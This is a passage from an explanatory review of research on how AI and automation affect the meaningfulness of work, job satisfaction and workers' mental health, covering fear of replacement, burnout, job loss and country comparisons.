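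The satisfaction result is less certain than the quality result, because chance could explain the differences between groups in how much their satisfaction ratings changed between the two days. Hosanagar and Ahn also told the approving students not to contribute any ideas, which is stricter than most jobs, since someone like Ben can at least rewrite a bad clause. The students used ChatGPT 3.5, a very old model by the time the study appeared in November 2026. With a current model, approving would probably be faster and might well produce better stories. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the gap in satisfaction to last longer, because they think it comes from people's wish to use their own judgement.

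Other experiments ask people to imagine a job instead of doing one. Nikolova and colleagues describe three by Zhang and Amos (2026), with 157, 166 and 379 Americans. Zhang and Amos interviewed digital artists and then wrote descriptions of three ways of working: creating a picture without AI, writing instructions for an AI system that creates it, and correcting pictures the system has made. In all three experiments, people expected the jobs involving AI to be less meaningful, mainly because they offered less autonomy and less chance to use one's skills. The difference was largest among people who care most about work for its own sake. In a similar study by Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2022), 104 people expected organising a company meeting with an AI system to be less meaningful than organising it with a human colleague.

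In an early experiment in 2023, Noy and Zhang gave some of 444 professionals access to ChatGPT for realistic writing tasks. Those with access reported higher job satisfaction and more confidence in their abilities, but the gain in satisfaction had disappeared two weeks later. ChatGPT had only just come out, so part of the gain may have been the pleasure of trying something new. Part of the losses in other experiments may likewise have been discomfort with something new, since researchers nearly always measure them in the first day or two.

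### Drudgery and enjoyable work

Workers are more likely to want AI to take over a task if they find it pointless. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US workers about 171 tasks they knew well. The workers rated how pointless each task felt, for example whether anything important would change if they stopped doing it, and how much they would want an AI system to do it for them completely, on a scale from 1 to 5. When a task was one standard deviation more pointless, their wish to hand it over was 0.39 points stronger. They also thought AI would need less of their help with more pointless tasks.

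The same job can contain both kinds of task. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs much less so. Other people value some of the tasks that workers rated as pointless, such as preparing, drafting and reviewing legal documents, which is roughly the work Ben misses. Ghia and colleagues point out that a task can feel pointless and still matter to the organisation, perhaps because it keeps a record of who decided what.

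In a larger survey by Shao and colleagues (2025), covering 1,500 US workers and 844 tasks, workers on the whole favoured automating 46% of the tasks. According to *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, they were comfortable with AI handling information but preferred to keep tasks that involve dealing with people or organising things.

However, AI's abilities don't match workers' wishes. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* appears to use the same 202 workers as Ghia and colleagues, but compares their ratings with each task's exposure to AI, as measured by patents. Workers associated the exposed tasks more strongly with creativity, happiness and freedom to decide how to work. The less exposed tasks involved more personal contact and emotional awareness. The researchers then had language models estimate ratings for more than 10,000 other tasks. These estimates agreed fairly well with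 the workers' ratings where both existed, but they are still predictions based on a small survey.

So AI could take over both the tasks people want to lose and many of those they want to keep. How meaningful a job remains depends partly on how the worker spends the freed hours. Suppose Ben used to split his 40-hour week equally between drafting, client meetings, checking documents and filling in forms. He rates the meaning of these tasks at 6, 5, 3 and 2 out of 7, so his average hour scored 4.

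| Tasks AI takes over | What Ben does with the free hours | Average score per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Forms | Client meetings | 4.75 |
| Drafting | Checking documents | 3.25 |
| Forms and drafting | Client meetings | 4.5 |
| Forms and drafting | Checking documents | 3.5 |

Ben can lose his favourite task and still have a more meaningful week, provided he spends the freed time with clients. This assumes that his thirtieth hour of meetings in a week would mean as much to him as his first, which is doubtful. Filling in forms may also have been a welcome rest between harder tasks. His firm will probably choose which tasks to automate by how much it saves, which has little to do with his ratings.

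AI can also add to the meaning of a job. *The impacts of Generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* suggests that it could open creative work to more people and let one person do what used to be several people's separate tasks. A designer who can also write the text and build the website sees a project through from start to finish, which many people find more meaningful than doing one part. (The writer and the web developer may feel differently.)

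### Surveys of workers

In the Finnish survey that Bryson and colleagues used to study fear of replacement, people who used AI more were no more or less satisfied with their jobs. But they were more engaged, meaning more energetic about their work and absorbed in it, and the most engaged were those for whom AI was an essential part of the job. Kauhanen and Rouvinen report the same results in a shorter brief, *AI Has a Neutral or Even Positive Association with the Well-Being*.

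These results count against the idea that AI generally makes work miserable, but they don't show that it makes people more engaged. People who are already enthusiastic about their work are probably quicker to try new tools, and employers may give AI to their keenest staff first. The data are from 2023, before AI had spread far in Finnish workplaces.

Industrial robots have been in use for much longer, so researchers can study their effects over more years. In *Robots, meaning, and self-determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2024) combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with data on the number of robots in 14 industries. They tried to separate the effect of robots from that of other changes in the same industries. They estimate that doubling the number of robots per worker lowers the meaningfulness of work by 0.9% and workers' autonomy by 1%.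 Robot numbers in the average industry rose by 389% between 2005 and 2020, which would imply that work became about 3.5% less meaningful.

The loss of meaning was similar for workers with different tasks and skills, but people with repetitive tasks lost more autonomy, while people who worked with computers, and so had some control over a machine, lost none. This is only indirect evidence about knowledge work, because industrial robots mostly do routine manual tasks such as lifting and packing. The estimates also average over everyone in an industry, including office staff who may never see a robot, so the effect on people who work beside one could be larger.

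One widely cited study of professionals is unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool helped materials scientists at a large company discover more materials but left 82% of them less satisfied with their work. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. The paper had seemed to be the best evidence that AI takes away the enjoyable part of skilled work, and the 82% figure still circulates in articles written before the announcement. The paper can no longer support that view, though MIT's announcement doesn't count against it.

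### Why effects at work look smaller than in imagined jobs

AI made work clearly less meaningful in Zhang and Amos's imagined jobs, but the effect was barely detectable in the slogan experiment, and AI use had no clear link with satisfaction in Finland. These results differ partly because the Finnish study measured satisfaction, which is not the same as meaning. But there are several other reasons to expect different results even if AI does make the tasks it is used for less meaningful.

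Most people use AI for only a small part of their work, so surveys of all workers could easily miss an effect on meaning. US workers used generative AI for 6.3% of their hours in mid-2026. If it lowered the meaning of those hours by 0.5 standard deviations, which is a large effect, the average loss over the whole week would be about 0.03 standard deviations. A survey comparing two groups would need roughly 17,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. If AI assisted 40% of people's hours, the average loss would be 0.2 standard deviations, and 400 people in each group would be enough. Surveys of heavy users should therefore be far more informative than surveys of everyone.

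This calculation assumes that the loss occurs only while people are using AI. If Wu and colleagues are right that boredom carries over to the next task, a few hours of AI use could affect much more of the week, and the effect should show up in surveys. It hasn't, which may mean that the boredom wears off quickly.

People also predict their own reactions badly. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, 37% of participants said they would pay more for a story by a human. Yet within this group, those who knew AI had written the story offered about as much to read the ending as those who thought a human had. Lost creativity stands out to someone reading a description of an artist correcting AI's pictures because they have nothing else to think about, whereas an artist who does that job also has colleagues, deadlines, a salary and some days when the picture turns out well.

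In studies of imagined jobs, AI is also usually in charge of the creative part, whereas workers with a choice can give it the tasks they like least. Workers who dislike using AI may avoid it or leave their jobs, so a survey of current users would miss them. Most imagined-job studies are small. Estimates from small samples vary a lot, and journals are more likely to publish the striking ones.

Most of these reasons would weaken if people used AI for more of their work and had less say in how they used it. If a programmer's employer expects her to have AI write nearly all her code, her situation is closer to that of Zhang and Amos's imagined artists than to that of a Finnish employee in 2023.

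### What engineers and other workers describe

Software engineers have more experience of AI automating their work than most professionals. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and held 53 interviews, publishing the results as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Some engineers missed writing code themselves and being absorbed in it for hours. One, who had programmed for 25 years, felt that being good at it was central to their job satisfaction. Others found they had never cared much about writing code, only about what it let them build, and were happy to build more. Several also said they now asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague.

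Some of these engineers miss writing code while others care mainly about the results, which matches the philosophers' disagreement about Ben. Asking colleagues fewer questions is a different kind of loss because it affects the social side of the job, which most experiments on AI and meaning don't measure.

Anthropic's staff use Claude far more than most people, and they may hesitate to criticise it to their employer. Their accounts can show how people react to AI, but not how common each reaction is. The same is true of the account from the engineer who left coding to work for the police.

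*Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?* (Horwath, 2026) describes a more general disillusionment. Horwath runs AI operations at a creative technology company and hears more and more of his peers talk about low motivation, poor sleep and a wish to make things by hand. On a train he listened to a man discuss profit margins on the phone for half an hour. The man then took out a hat he was knitting for his niece and, for the first time that morning, looked proud and excited.

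Horwath's peers suspect that knowledge work may always have been pointless. If they are right, AI has made them question whether their jobs had any meaning more than it has taken that meaning away. But people who are tired or worried about their future also tend to see less point in what they do, and Horwath notes that the mood is infectious. His essay can't show whether his peers have discovered something about their work or are just temporarily unhappy.

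### Task design and workers' say

The experiments suggest that people fare worst when their share of the work is approving AI's output. Hosanagar and Ahn's students did better when they took part in early decisions, such as what the story was about, even if ChatGPT then wrote most of it. Nikolova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sadeghian and others in which people expected a job with AI to be more meaningful if they stayed involved in decisions and remained accountable for the result.

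For Ben, this could mean deciding what an agreement needs to achieve and outlining its main terms before the software drafts it. He would use more of his skill and could point to one of his own ideas in the final contract. But if he loved finding the right wording, writing an outline won't replace that.

All three ways of working took the students about the same time, but at a law firm in 2026, involving people more may take longer. Suppose Ben needs 30 minutes to approve a draft and two hours if he outlines it first, and his time costs the firm $150 an hour. Involving him then costs an extra $225 per contract, which the firm will pay only if the contracts are better or if it would otherwise risk losing him. It could have him outline one contract in five, which would reduce the average extra cost to $45 per contract. He would probably also become better at spotting errors in the other four.

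Wu and colleagues recommend alternating between AI-assisted and solo work, but their advice on the order is not entirely consistent. They suggest following AI-assisted tasks with engaging solo work, but also starting the day with demanding solo work and using AI later. The second suggestion fits their results better, because motivation fell when people worked alone after using AI. They don't report testing either suggestion. If the solo task is interesting enough, the order may not matter much.

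Since people value different tasks, it makes sense to ask them before redesigning their jobs. Many lawyers would gladly never draft another lease, but Ben would like to draft more of them. Automating drafting for everyone would help those lawyers and hurt Ben, while letting each lawyer choose might satisfy both. Workers' answers aren't always reliable, though. A lawyer who is afraid of losing her job may say she loves every task, and one who gives away all her easy tasks may regret it after a month of only hard ones.

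Asking workers could also improve the software. In the survey behind *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, workers wanted AI systems that are straightforward, tolerant and practical. The 197 developers in a parallel survey put more emphasis on politeness, strictness and imagination. Both groups wanted systems that adapt to their users.

Nikolova and colleagues suggest giving workers more control over how they use AI and a say in decisions about adopting it, for example through works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in many European firms. The robot study offers some support for this, as people who worked with computers kept their autonomy. But those people may have had better jobs to begin with, and the finding doesn't show whether a say in adoption decisions would help.

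A trial in a real workplace would be more convincing than any of this evidence. A law firm could randomly assign some teams to outline contracts before the software drafts them and others only to approve the drafts. After a year, it could compare the lawyers' sense of meaning, the quality of the contracts and the number of people who quit. A trial with 100 lawyers in each group could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so several firms would have to run the same trial to find a smaller one.

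## Mental health

People can come to find their work pointless, or worry about AI for years, without becoming ill or needing treatment. Studies of AI and mental health are therefore of little use unless readers know how serious a problem they measured and what might have caused it.

### Worry, distress, burnout and disorder

| | What it is | Usual measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Thinking about something bad that may happen | One or two survey questions | Carla reads another forecast about lawyers and thinks about her mortgage |
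| Distress | Feeling nervous, low or hopeless in recent weeks | A short questionnaire with a total score | She has felt hopeless on most days this month |
| Burnout | Exhaustion and detachment caused by work | A questionnaire about work | She is worn out by Monday lunchtime and no longer cares about her clients |
| Diagnosed disorder | An illness, such as depression, that a clinician has identified | An interview or medical records | Her doctor diagnoses depression |

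Distress scores can lead to overestimates of mental illness, because people without a disorder can also score high, as someone whose father died last week probably would. Medical records lead to underestimates because they leave out people who are ill but never see a doctor.

Studies of job insecurity and depression can reach different results depending on how they measure depression. *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health*, a Danish study, reviews earlier research on temporary workers, whose jobs are insecure by contract. Among 107,828 employees in Finland, temporary staff were no more likely than permanent staff to take sick leave or retire early because of depression. But in a Swedish study of 600 workers, temporary staff had 79% higher odds of saying they had felt depressed in the past year. Both results could be right if temporary workers feel worse but avoid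 sick leave because they want another contract.

Some clinicians want a separate name for the harm that fear of AI can cause. Wilson (2026), in *Can AI use harm workers' mental health?*, describes one proposal, "AI replacement dysfunction". Its co-author calls it a proposed clinical construct, so it is not yet an established diagnosis, and nobody can say how common it is.

AI could harm a worker's mental health through the fear of losing a job, the loss itself, or the experience of working with AI. Carla's distress comes from the fear of losing her job, and Ben's from working with AI. Anna lost her job and felt better, which is unusual. A lawyer could go through all three in one year if her firm brings in drafting software in January, announces a staffing review in June and dismisses her in December. A survey that only finds more distress among AI users doesn't show which of the three caused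 it.

### Job insecurity and depression

Most research on the fear of losing a job predates ChatGPT and doesn't record why people feel insecure. Rönnblad and colleagues pooled many of these studies and, according to the Danish review, found that employees who felt insecure had 1.52 times the odds of later mental ill health (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 1.70). If 16% of secure employees developed psychological problems, this ratio would imply that about 22% of insecure employees did.

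Estimates from single studies are less precise. *Precarious Work as Risk Factor for 5-Year Increase in Depressive Symptoms* reports that men in insecure work had 2.47 times the odds of a rise in depressive symptoms over five years. For women the ratio was 1.41, which could be due to chance. Some other studies also found a higher risk among men, but this study's uncertainty ranges for men and women overlap so much that it is weak evidence of a difference.

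*Effects of Lifetime Unemployment Experience and Job Insecurity* followed 7,073 German workers for two years and found that doctors newly diagnosed depression more often among those who felt insecure in their jobs. However, the insecure group had less education and took home about €1,380 a month, compared with €1,830 for the others. Researchers can adjust for pay, but people in worse jobs tend to have other problems that surveys don't record.

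Depression could also cause job insecurity. *Reciprocal longitudinal associations between job insecurity and depressive symptoms*, a Swedish study, tested both directions by surveying 965 working women aged 35 or under every two years. Women who were one standard deviation more insecure had depressive symptoms 0.11 standard deviations higher two years later, after adjusting for their earlier symptoms. The effect of depression on later insecurity was 0.06 and not statistically significant. This supports the view that insecurity harms mental health, but it doesn't rule out the reverse, because the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

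A study of couples expecting their first child provides contrary evidence. *Prepartum working conditions predict mental health symptoms 14 months postpartum* reports that job insecurity during pregnancy predicted depression 14 months after the birth, but that the link disappeared after adjustment for earlier symptoms. The insecure parents may already have been more depressed for other reasons. Years of insecurity may also have caused those earlier symptoms, in which case adjusting for them hides part of the harm. And new parents have so much else on their minds that their jobs may matter unusually little.

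Together, these studies make it likely that insecurity causes some depression, though probably less than the pooled figure implies. But they may not apply well to fear of AI. 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, describes research led by the psychologist Tahira Probst on people who fear that their whole occupation will disappear. A bartender whose bar closes can work at another one, but a medical transcriptionist replaced by a machine may find no similar job. If losing an occupation is worse than losing a job, fearing it may be worse too, and the older studies would underestimate the harm to professionals.

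Probst's team surveyed workers in 18 industries about behaviour such as arriving late and browsing unrelated websites. They found more of it among people who feared for their occupation, especially in industries highly exposed to AI. They think such workers find it easier to excuse conduct they would normally disapprove of. This is evidence that the fear affects how people behave at work, but the team has not directly tested whether it makes them ill.

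### Fear of AI in Japan

*The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation* (Yamada, Kursim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Keio University in Tokyo, analysed an online survey of 9,117 employed people in Japan who had used AI. Between December 2025 and February 2026, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they were anxious about AI replacing their job. They also completed the K6, a six-question scale that measures distress over the past 30 days from 0 to 24. About 14% scored 13 or more, which counts as severe distress.

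Each person answered only once, so a simple comparison couldn't separate the effect of fear on distress from the effect of distress on fear. Yamada and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects distress only by changing how afraid people are. Their instrument was the International Labour Organization (ILO) score for how exposed each person's type of job is to AI. A gloomy temperament can make a clerk more afraid without changing how much clerical work AI can do. So if people in exposed jobs are both more afraid and more distressed, the extra distress should come from the fear.

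In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of fear = difference in distress between exposed and unexposed jobs ÷ difference in fear between them.

People in a job with an exposure score of 0.6 are an estimated 0.39 points more afraid on the seven-point scale, and 0.32 points more distressed on the K6, than people in a job with a score of 0.1. These two scores span nearly the full range in the study. Dividing 0.32 by 0.39 gives 0.82 points of distress for each point of fear. The 95% range for this estimate runs from about −0.4 to 2.0, so this version of the analysis doesn't show whether fear raises distress.

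The main model, which treats the answers as ordered categories, gives an equally unclear result for the whole sample. But it finds that fear increases distress among people aged 35 or under and among the self-employed. It also finds an effect in the whole sample when the instrument is a Japanese index of automation risk, which covers robots as well as AI. Among university graduates, the group closest to knowledge workers, the estimates mostly point towards harm but could be due to chance.

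Yamada and colleagues suggest that young people suffer more because they have more working years ahead of them, and the self-employed because they can't easily move to another job. The evidence is stronger for young people, since the sample included 4,234 of them. It included only 587 self-employed people, and the exposure scores predicted their fear poorly.

All of these results depend on exposure affecting distress only through fear. Suppose exposed jobs are mostly desk jobs that give people little say over their day, and this alone raises distress by 0.32 points. The calculation would still give 0.82 even if fear had no effect. Because exposed and unexposed workers differ only slightly in how afraid they are, even a very small difference in the jobs themselves can produce a large false effect.

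Yamada and colleagues argue that the exposure score is purely technical and unrelated to anyone's state of mind. That is true of the score, but jobs with high scores may still differ from other jobs in ways that affect mood. They also argue that the score measures what AI could do, not whether an employer has introduced it. But everyone in the sample has used AI, and people in exposed jobs may well use it more at work. They adjust for education and type of employment, which helps, but a graduate who processes insurance claims and a graduate who teaches chemistry can match on both and have very different working lives. The study does not adjust for occupation, and the survey recorded only nine broad types of job.

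The size of some estimates suggests that the assumption fails. In the simple version, each point of fear lowers the meaningfulness of work by 1.02 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Someone who went from no fear to the greatest fear would lose about six points, twice the scale's range. A more natural explanation is that people in exposed jobs, such as clerks, found their work less meaningful before anyone worried about AI. The distress estimates also seem too large. With the Japanese index, going from the lowest fear to the highest would raise a typical person's risk of severe distress from, say, 5% to about 54%.

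The study is reasonable evidence that young workers in jobs exposed to AI are more distressed, but much weaker evidence that fear of AI is the reason. Following the same people over several years would help test that explanation, particularly if a new model suddenly made some of their occupations more exposed.

### Overwork as a defence

People who are afraid of losing their job might work less, because it seems pointless, or more, because they hope to be the one who stays. Yamada and colleagues' theory predicts that they will work less, on the grounds that workers make an effort partly to keep a job they value and have less reason to do so if the job will soon disappear. But their main model showed no clear link between fear and doing the bare minimum, possibly because slacking off would make a worker an obvious candidate for dismissal.

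A Chinese study published in *Frontiers in Public Health* on 24 November 2026 found signs of the second reaction, which its researchers call "defensive workaholism", according to SmarterArticles. *Трудоголизм связали с угрозой автоматизации* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, reports that the study surveyed 337 employees in information and communication technology. They were asked how much they worried about new technology replacing staff, how meaningful they found their work and how prone they were to overwork. A month later, the same people answered questions about burnout.

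People who were more afraid were also more prone to overwork, and the link was stronger among those who found their work more meaningful. People who overworked had more signs of burnout a month later. This fits the possibility that people who love their work may wear themselves out trying to keep it, because they have more to lose if they are dismissed.

The month between the surveys is only limited help in establishing cause and effect. As Коммерсантъ points out, the researchers measured burnout only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had changed. People who overwork may already have been burned out at the time of the first. The data on fear, meaning and overwork all come from the first survey, so it is also unknown which of these came first. Overwork might, since someone who has always worked 60 hours a week has built her life around her job and would have good reason to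 find it meaningful and to dread losing it.

If defensive overwork is real, it is partly futile. Suppose a firm plans to keep six of its eight junior lawyers, and all eight start working ten extra hours a week to be among the six. The firm still dismisses two, so everyone's chance of staying is unchanged and all eight are exhausted. The researchers advise employers to judge the quality of work and a person's contribution to the team, to limit messages outside working hours, and, before introducing AI, to explain how people's tasks will change. Judging quality and contribution seems the most promising, because long hours would no longer make anyone look safer.

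### Health after losing a job

Evidence about job loss is much stronger than evidence about the fear of it, partly because researchers can see when a job loss happens. *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009), by Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser, combined 237 studies that compared people at a single point in time and 87 that followed people over time. Unemployed people were 0.51 standard deviations more distressed than employed people, and 34% of them had psychological problems, compared with 16% of those in work.

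People with poor mental health are more likely to lose a job and slower to find another, which explains some of the difference in mental health between unemployed and employed people. But Paul and Moser found these effects weak. Further evidence that unemployment causes distress comes from studies that followed people through job loss, and from natural experiments such as factory closures, where everyone loses their job regardless of their health.

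Losing a job may shorten a person's life. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter linked employment records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. Among men who had worked at their firm for many years, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50% to 100% higher than expected. If 2 in every 1,000 such men would normally die in a year, that means 1 or 2 extra deaths per 1,000. Twenty years later, their death rate was still 10% to 15% higher. If that lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

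Mortality rose more among men whose earnings fell further, which suggests that lost income is part of the reason. This doesn't show how many of the deaths were related to mental health, because people with less money may also eat worse or put off seeing a doctor.

The harm can outlast unemployment. In the German study of doctors' diagnoses, employed people who had once been out of work for a long time were more likely to develop depression than those who hadn't, and the risk was highest among those who also felt insecure in their current job. A lawyer who finds new work after a year's search may therefore fear AI more than she did before, and that fear may do her more harm.

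These findings probably overstate the harm to the average professional. Paul and Moser found that unemployment distressed white-collar workers less than blue-collar workers, and men more than women. The men in Pennsylvania lost jobs in a region where industry was collapsing, whereas professionals usually have more savings and better health to start with. But if AI takes over the same work at every employer, professionals' losses may be closer to those of the steelworkers. The harm is also likely to be greater than average for people who have built their identity around success at work, since they seem to take even a planned retirement badly.

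### Years of fear compared with losing the job

Fear of losing a job usually harms mental health less than unemployment does, but it can last much longer. *Is an insecure job better for health than having no job* reviews studies that measured both job insecurity and unemployment. Each had a statistically significant link with poor health in 16 of 24 analyses. Their effects may still differ in severity, because small and large effects can both be statistically significant. In one study, unemployment was linked to a rise of 2.2 points on a scale of general mental health and insecurity to a rise of 1.1. In another, insecure employees and unemployed people had the same average anxiety score.

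In the larger reviews, unemployment is associated with a rise in the share of people with psychological problems from 16% to 34%, or 18 points, and job insecurity with a rise from 16% to about 22%. If both associations were causal and the harm simply added up over time, nearly three years of insecurity would do roughly as much damage as one year of unemployment. Carla could easily fear for her job for longer than that.

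Fear of job loss could do more harm across a profession than job loss itself because it affects more people. Suppose 18% of a million professionals expect AI to eliminate their job, as in Gallup's survey, and 1% are out of work because of it. Fear would account for about 11,600 extra people with psychological problems, and unemployment for 1,800. These totals are probably too high, since some people were distressed before they feared for their job or lost it, and many who expect their job to disappear are not very upset about it. But fear would still account for more cases than unemployment if its effect were only a fifth of the one assumed here.

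Harm from fear might also build up slowly. In Yamada and colleagues' theory, mental health is a stock that people build up through rest and friendship and that stress wears away. For example, someone who adds 10 units a year and loses 10% of the stock would stay at 100. If fear raised the loss to 12%, the stock would fall to 98 after one year, about 92 after five, and eventually about 83. A study that followed people for only a month would miss nearly all of this decline. Nobody has shown that mental health behaves this way, and people may instead get used to a threat that never arrives.

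### Working with AI

AI could also harm people who feel secure, by changing the working day. Suppose Ben used to write two agreements a day and now approves 16, spending half an hour on each. He works the same eight hours but has eight times as many chances to miss an expensive error. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI's risks to workers, cites an analysis of 164,000 workers' responses at 1,111 employers which found that AI makes work faster, denser and more complex. It also cites a survey of 1,488 US workers who use AI, in which 14% reported symptoms such as headaches, "brain fog" and slower decisions. The survey can't show how many of them would have had these symptoms anyway.

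Findings on burnout are mixed. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* reports that people who used AI more had slightly more burnout later, with less reliable evidence that burnout led people to use AI. But *Associations between digital and automated work and psychosocial outcomes*, which uses data from a large German health study, found no significant link between digital work and burnout symptoms. Digital work covers far more than AI, so the German result may not apply to the newest tools.

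The effect probably depends on how people come to use AI. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, covers one study in which people who felt strained by AI were more exhausted, while those who felt capable of using it were less so. Another study linked AI to burnout through job insecurity and through work that interfered with family life. If that is typical, some of the apparent harm of using AI comes from fear of being replaced by it. Most of the research in the review is observational, so it can't establish these causal links.

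Loneliness is another possible cause. 虎嗅网's *AI 同事”，把人干抑郁了* (2026), a Chinese article on AI and depression at work, reports that Fiona Fung, who leads engineering teams at Anthropic, found her engineers becoming lonely as they worked with AI agents instead of colleagues. Her team responded with hackathons and pair-programming lunches. The article also reports that Meta moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into a new department, many of them to label data for training AI. Some Meta employees, whose distress had little to do with fear of unemployment, reportedly hoped to be laid off because the severance package seemed better than staying.

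According to 虎嗅网, several Silicon Valley therapists told a San Francisco newspaper in April 2026 that demand from technology workers was rising sharply and that their clients' despair was deeper than before. One of them, Candice Thompson, gave a similar account in November. In *Psychotherapist Says Workers May Be Struggling With AI* (Mousicos, 2026), she describes workers under pressure from talk of job losses and from companies that have abruptly become AI businesses.

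These reports are good evidence that some people are suffering, and they can reveal problems that surveys don't cover. For instance, some clients were more distressed by the harm their own products might do than by the thought of losing their jobs. But the reports can't show how common such distress is. A therapist could fill her week with 30 clients who despair about AI whether 1% of the city's technology workers felt that way or 20% did. She also sees only people who seek therapy and can pay for it, in the place where people probably talk about AI the most.

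### AI and robots in Germany and the United States

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Wellbeing of Workers* (2025), Osea Giuntella and two other economists tested whether AI was harming workers, using a German survey that followed the same people between 2000 and 2020. They compared workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, using difference-in-differences, and found no significant harm on average to well-being or mental health. Physical health seemed to improve slightly, mainly among people without a degree, perhaps because their work became less strenuous.

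An analysis using workers' own reports of contact with AI, instead of occupational scores, found small declines in satisfaction with life and work. Those reports describe people's actual jobs more closely, but an unhappy worker may also be quicker to notice AI and blame it. The data end two years before ChatGPT, when AI could recommend products and inspect parts but couldn't draft a contract, so the study is only weakly reassuring about professionals in 2026.

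Industrial robots had worse effects on mental health in the US than in Germany. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues compared areas of the US with different numbers of industrial robots. Where robots spread further, injuries at work fell by about 1.2 per 100 workers, but mental health problems and deaths related to drugs or alcohol rose. In Germany, robots made work less physically demanding and reduced disability, with no significant effect on mental health.

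虎嗅网 links robots to a rise of 37.8 drug and alcohol deaths per 100,000 Americans. That figure is hard to believe as an estimate of the robots' effect, because drug overdoses from all causes killed about 33 in every 100,000 Americans in 2022, near the peak of the opioid epidemic. It is more credible that robots increased these deaths by a smaller amount, but even that increase could partly reflect the epidemic, which was severe in many industrial areas at about the time robots arrived.

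The researchers suspect that stronger job protection and a better safety net spared German workers. Job protection makes dismissal less likely, and a safety net makes it less costly. Halving either the risk or the cost would halve Carla's expected loss, but she might sleep better with the safety net, since worry about the mortgage keeps her awake. Job protection could also make things worse for David, because firms that can't easily dismiss people are more careful about hiring them.

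In Paul and Moser's review, unemployment did more harm to mental health in countries with weak unemployment protection and unequal incomes, which gives this explanation some support. But the comparison between Germany and the US is not a clean test of it. The American results cover everyone in an area, including people who lost their jobs and turned to drink. The German results come from surveys that follow individual workers, and people in serious trouble often stop answering. Opioids were also far easier to get in the US, so the same amount of despair could have led to more deaths there.

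Other European studies do not fit this explanation well. Yamada and colleagues cite Abeliansky and colleagues, who also used German data and found that robots did worsen workers' mental health, mainly by making them worry about their jobs. They also cite Blasco and colleagues, who found that French workers in jobs open to automation were more likely to report severe mental disorders, apparently because they feared having to change jobs. France protects employees at least as strongly as Germany does. Employment protection may prevent the worst outcomes, such as deaths, but do little to reduce workers' fears about their jobs.

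A better test would compare people within one country, for example workers just above and just below the age at which they qualify for longer unemployment benefits. If longer benefits protect mental health, those just above that age should be less distressed by the same threat from AI. Health insurance would be worth testing separately. Many Americans get theirs through their employer, so a lawyer who loses her job may also lose her cover for therapy.
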